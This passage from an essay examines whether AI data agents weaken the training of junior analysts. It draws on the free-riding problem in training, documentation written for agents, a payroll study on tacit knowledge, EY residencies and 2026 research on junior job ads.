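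A company could recruit senior analysts from competitors instead of training its own, as long as somebody else trains them. Each company therefore has a reason to leave training to the others. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are now joining smaller companies that used to struggle to attract them. Those companies may train the next generation, and a beginner there may see more of the business than one who updates a single report at a large company. However, a small company may have no senior analyst for the beginner to learn from.

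The problem may also be smaller than Ide's argument suggests. Companies that build data agents have to write down definitions and known traps that used to exist only in people's memories, and new analysts can read them too. They can learn in a minute that `sales_daily` lacks website sales, which could otherwise take weeks and an embarrassing mistake to discover. Agents also let beginners investigate more questions, so someone who used to spend Monday on a weekly report could spend it finding out why Duluth's sales stopped. Whether beginners learn more this way probably depends on whether they do the investigating or only pass on the agent's answer. Nobody seems to have tracked junior analysts long enough to find out.

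The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers indirect evidence that experience is keeping its value. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from formal education. But the study used a language model to score jobs for each kind of knowledge, and the pattern for young workers wasn't significant after allowing for degrees. Analysts' work also involves both kinds, since the scoring counts analysing data as formal knowledge and solving ill-defined problems as tacit.

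Companies have published little about changes to junior data roles. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example from related work: the accounting and consulting firm EY is trying longer residencies that give beginners real projects and decisions earlier. Lorica also notes that companies adopting AI more often report retraining existing staff than laying them off, which helps analysts who already have a job but not graduates looking for one.

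*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) finds that employers changed both which junior jobs they advertised and the tasks within those jobs, often together. In some groups of ads, junior hiring grew while the work became less exposed to AI, and in others hiring shrank while the work became more exposed. For a data team, the first pattern might mean hiring a beginner to work with the sales department to agree on definitions, while an AI agent writes the queries. That beginner would need more of a senior analyst's time than one who refreshes reports, so a team that used to hire three beginners might be able to train only one.
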